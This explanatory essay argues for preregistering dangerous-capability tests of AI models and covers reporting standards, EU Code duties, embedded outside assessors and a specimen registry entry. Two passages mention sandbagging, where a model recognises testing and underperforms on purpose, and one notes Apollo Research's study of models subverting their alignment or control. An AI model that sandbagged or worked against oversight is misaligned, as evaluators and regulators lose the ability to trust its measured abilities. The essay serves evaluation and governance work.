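The number of attempts allowed can determine the result. Suppose testers ask a model to break into 40 simulated company networks, and safeguards apply if it gets into four or more. Each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. If the testers allow one attempt per network, the chance of triggering the safeguards is less than 0.1%. If they allow ten and count a network as breached if any attempt succeeds, the chance is about 54%.

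A company can also use the best-of-ten trick in reverse, by testing ten equally good set-ups and reporting only the lowest score.

Before testing, the company also has to name the score that would trigger action. Otherwise, a company that expected to act at 60% could see a score of 63.7% and decide that 70% was the sensible limit. McCaslin and colleagues recommend preregistration partly to prevent this.

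### Why a failed test can't prove safety

One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that these testers, with their tools and budget, didn't get it to. For example, a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test. An attacker who makes 500 attempts with the same model has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

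Running more attempts corrects for bad luck but not for a poor test set-up. If the testers never give the model a tool it needs, it may fail 10,000 times in testing and then succeed immediately for an attacker who has the tool. McCaslin and colleagues note that people very often find new ways to improve a model's performance after its release. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

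A company can conclude from a low score only that it didn't find the ability with the effort it made. That is less reassuring if likely attackers could make a greater effort. Requiring a minimum effort doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it stops a company from presenting an afternoon of testing as evidence of safety.

### Two voluntary reporting standards

One of STREAM's 28 criteria deals directly with preregistration. To meet the minimum, a company must describe the evidence that would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also disclose whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

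A company can apparently get full credit by admitting that it registered nothing. The reporting template includes the wording "was / was not registered", and McCaslin and colleagues explain that they are assessing the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. That is reasonable for a reporting standard, and a published admission could embarrass a company into doing better next time. But a regulator that wanted preregistration would have to ask for it separately.

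The example McCaslin and colleagues give of a good answer is much stricter. In it, the company sends its conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before testing. It will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five things happen, such as the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues let a company change its interpretation later if it discloses the change.

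*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers AI tests more generally. Its reporting framework is based on 52 papers selected in a preregistered review of research on good testing practice, and it includes "development and design preregistration" among the items on test design. However, the paper's online platform collects only information likely to appear in published reports and leaves commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. A governance body therefore couldn't use the platform alone as a registry.

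The platform does show how incomplete current reporting is. It covers more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model-measure combinations, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually couldn't compare it with anyone else's. If companies often omit the settings they used, they are unlikely to disclose their planned settings voluntarily.

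### Duties under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act is binding law and places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and companies may show compliance by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's powers to request information, access models and recall them were due to start on 2 August 2026.

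Companies that sign the Code take on several duties that would make selective reporting harder.

| Subject | What signatories must do |
|---|---|
| Danger levels | Define levels that are "measurable", including at least one the model hasn't reached |
| Elicitation | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk |
| Results | Give the EU's AI Office "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" |
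| Examples | Provide "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant test |
| Outside testing | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model too, with some exceptions |
| Forecasts | Estimate when a future model will exceed the highest danger level reached so far |

The elicitation duty is the most useful of these for a danger test, because it ties the minimum effort to what an attacker could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) presents this duty alongside what eight developers disclosed about their testing. It lists practices such as flexible computing limits in cybersecurity tests and results based on five attempts in some weapons tests. These disclosures let outsiders judge the effort, but companies can still choose how much effort to make after seeing early results.

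The Code's evaluation duties don't include registering a test plan before a test. The closest equivalent is the duty to write down the danger levels and how the company will use them. The company must finalise this document at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also date and explain any later change. These rules create a good record of when a company changed its danger levels, but a company could finish most of its testing before finalising the first version. Requiring the document before the first full danger test would prevent this with little extra work.

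### Who could hold the registry

A registry should be kept by a body that doesn't gain from the result and can keep dangerous material secret. Government AI security institutes are an obvious choice. Their staff can understand the tests, and a company could deposit its plan with them without publishing it. But the institutes often lack legal power. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU safety rules praised the British institute's recruitment but noted that it has no regulation to enforce.

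The EU's AI Office has stronger powers and already receives the companies' reports. The same experts wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which suggests they doubted it could check everything it receives. Standards bodies could write the common form and define terms such as "attempt". They would be less suited to running secret tests, which would require specialist staff and secure computers.

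Outsiders working inside the companies could compare a registered plan with the test actually run. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

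Those redactions were extensive in an early case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that they can't check much of the reasoning.

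Preregistration would be especially useful when readers can't see the tests. If an assessor publishes a rule beforehand, such as "we will report a high risk if the model passes three of these five tests", readers can check that the conclusion follows from the reported number of passes, though they would still have to trust the assessor's count.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Two of the assessors disclosed part of their plans in advance:

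- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. It names four areas to examine, including whether training encourages this. Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what its staff plan to assess in six weeks, what they expect to publish and the conditions they will work under.

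These announcements make it harder for an assessor to drop a subject quietly, but naming a subject doesn't define what would count as a bad result. If Apollo found one attempt at subversion in 10,000 runs, readers could disagree about whether that was alarming. Setting a threshold beforehand would narrow that disagreement.

Critics doubt that the assessors have enough access or independence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw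 its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

The objection about withdrawal is the most serious, because it applies even if every assessor is scrupulous. A separate registry holder would help a little, because the unfinished test would stay on the public record if a company ended an assessor's access halfway through.

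### The White House accord

Six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

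None of these published commitments mentions specifying tests in advance, and none sets a date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet tested anything.

The January standards could include such a rule. Before every major danger test, each company could promise to tell its auditor the minimum effort it will put into the test and the result that would trigger action. Without that information, an auditor can confirm that a company ran a test and followed its own procedures, but can't tell whether it changed the pass mark after seeing the score.

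The accord also leaves the quality of the auditors in doubt. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues for rules to protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work in the auditing business and might gain from stricter rules, but a company choosing between two auditors does have a reason to prefer the one that will ask fewer questions. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which could let the government set qualifications for auditors.

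### A specimen registry entry

The invented company is about to release Model 7 and wants to claim that the model isn't good enough at breaking into networks to need special safeguards. Its entry could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With at least the effort below, Model 7 breaks into fewer than four of 40 simulated company networks |
| Registration | 1 March 2027, with a government AI security institute |
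| Model version | The exact version planned for release, tested with and without its safeguards; the higher score counts |
| Test material | 40 networks built by the institute, which posts a hash of the files; the company sees none of them beforehand |
| Minimum preparation | Four specialists spend 20 working days improving the prompts and tools on ten practice networks |
| Attempts | Ten per network for each version, with at least $500 of computing available for each attempt |
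| Human help | None after an attempt starts |
| Grading | A program checks whether the model has copied a marked file; one successful attempt is enough for a network to count |
| Check on the effort | An older model broke into all ten practice networks; if Model 7 breaks into fewer than eight, the test is void |
| Result that would refute the claim | Model 7 breaks into four or more of the 40 networks |
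| Consequence | Only vetted customers may use Model 7 until outsiders have tested stronger safeguards |
| Stopping rule | The testers complete all the attempts, even after a fourth network |
| Earlier trials | The company lists every previous test of Model 7 on similar tasks |
| Duty to report | The institute publishes the score, cost and any departures from the plan within 30 days, even if the score is zero or the test is void |

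The company would otherwise benefit from a badly prepared test, so the table includes a check on the effort, and a void test should count as a refutation until somebody repeats it properly. If Model 7 can't do what an older model did, the set-up is most likely at fault. The check isn't perfect, because a sandbagging model could do well on the practice networks and badly on the real ones.

If Model 7 breaks into three networks, the claim holds. The company may announce that the model broke into three of the 40 networks with the stated effort, but not that it "cannot hack". Because three is close to the limit, the company should also expect the next version to cross it.

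A score of zero is a null result, and the institute must publish it too. Readers can then compare it with the next model's score and see how quickly the ability is developing.

Running 400 attempts at $500 each would cost about $200,000 in computing for each version, plus the specialists' pay. That is a lot for a small company but trivial for the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Objections

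The most obvious objection to a public plan is that it could help attackers. A detailed test of biological weapons skills might list the hardest steps in making a weapon. A sealed deposit partly reduces this risk by keeping the test secret, but then the public can't judge whether the test was any good. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including its statement in the published report. This requires trusting the third party, but that is better than publishing the details.

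Companies also change their models faster than anyone could review a new registration. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is too late for some risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. One answer is to register the procedure once and apply it at agreed points, such as each time the computing used in training doubles. The company would then file only the new version's name and date. The EU Code already has companies define such points for lighter tests and lets them reuse an earlier assessment for a model that is similarly safe or safer.

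Large companies might take over the process. They employ many of the experts who would write the standards, and they could argue for limits that their own models already meet. Heavy paperwork would also burden their smaller rivals. The EU Code's drafters expected its safety duties to cover only about five to 15 companies, and the Code lets smaller firms give less detail. That is sensible when testing for danger, because the strongest models matter most there. People with no stake in the large companies should set the pass marks and publish their reasons, so that the companies can't choose limits that suit them.

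Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Medical researchers often registered one outcome and reported another without journals objecting, and a company could fill in every field of an AI registry just as carelessly. Reuel and colleagues warn that evaluators have historically made little use of forms they must complete by hand. Checking entries matters more than making them long. The registry should therefore pay people to compare plans with results and publish the differences by company.

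### What needs a law and what buyers can ask for now

Danger tests need to be required by law, because a company that tests thoroughly is itself harmed by a bad result. If testing were voluntary, a cautious company would be more likely than a careless rival to find a reason for delay. The case for a legal requirement is strongest for models that a company uses only internally, since no customer can ask for evidence. A short law could require the company, before testing, to file the minimum testing effort, the result that would trigger action and the consequence of that result. The company would then have to report the outcome to a regulator that can restrict the model.

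Claims about useful abilities mostly don't need a new law, because others can withhold something the company wants, such as a sale. A hospital buying software to read scans could ask each seller to register an accuracy figure, then test all the systems on 1,000 of its own unpublished scans. If a seller claimed 95% and its system got 90% right, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, since the margin of error is about two percentage points. The hospital could write a refund for such a shortfall into the contract.

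Research funders could make registration a condition of grants for testing AI and withhold the final payment until the researchers report every planned result. Journals and conferences could require a registration number for claimed success rates and ask a reviewer to compare the registration with the paper. Journals and conferences have less influence over large AI companies, which can publish on their own websites. A government department has more influence because it can require registration in its large software contracts.
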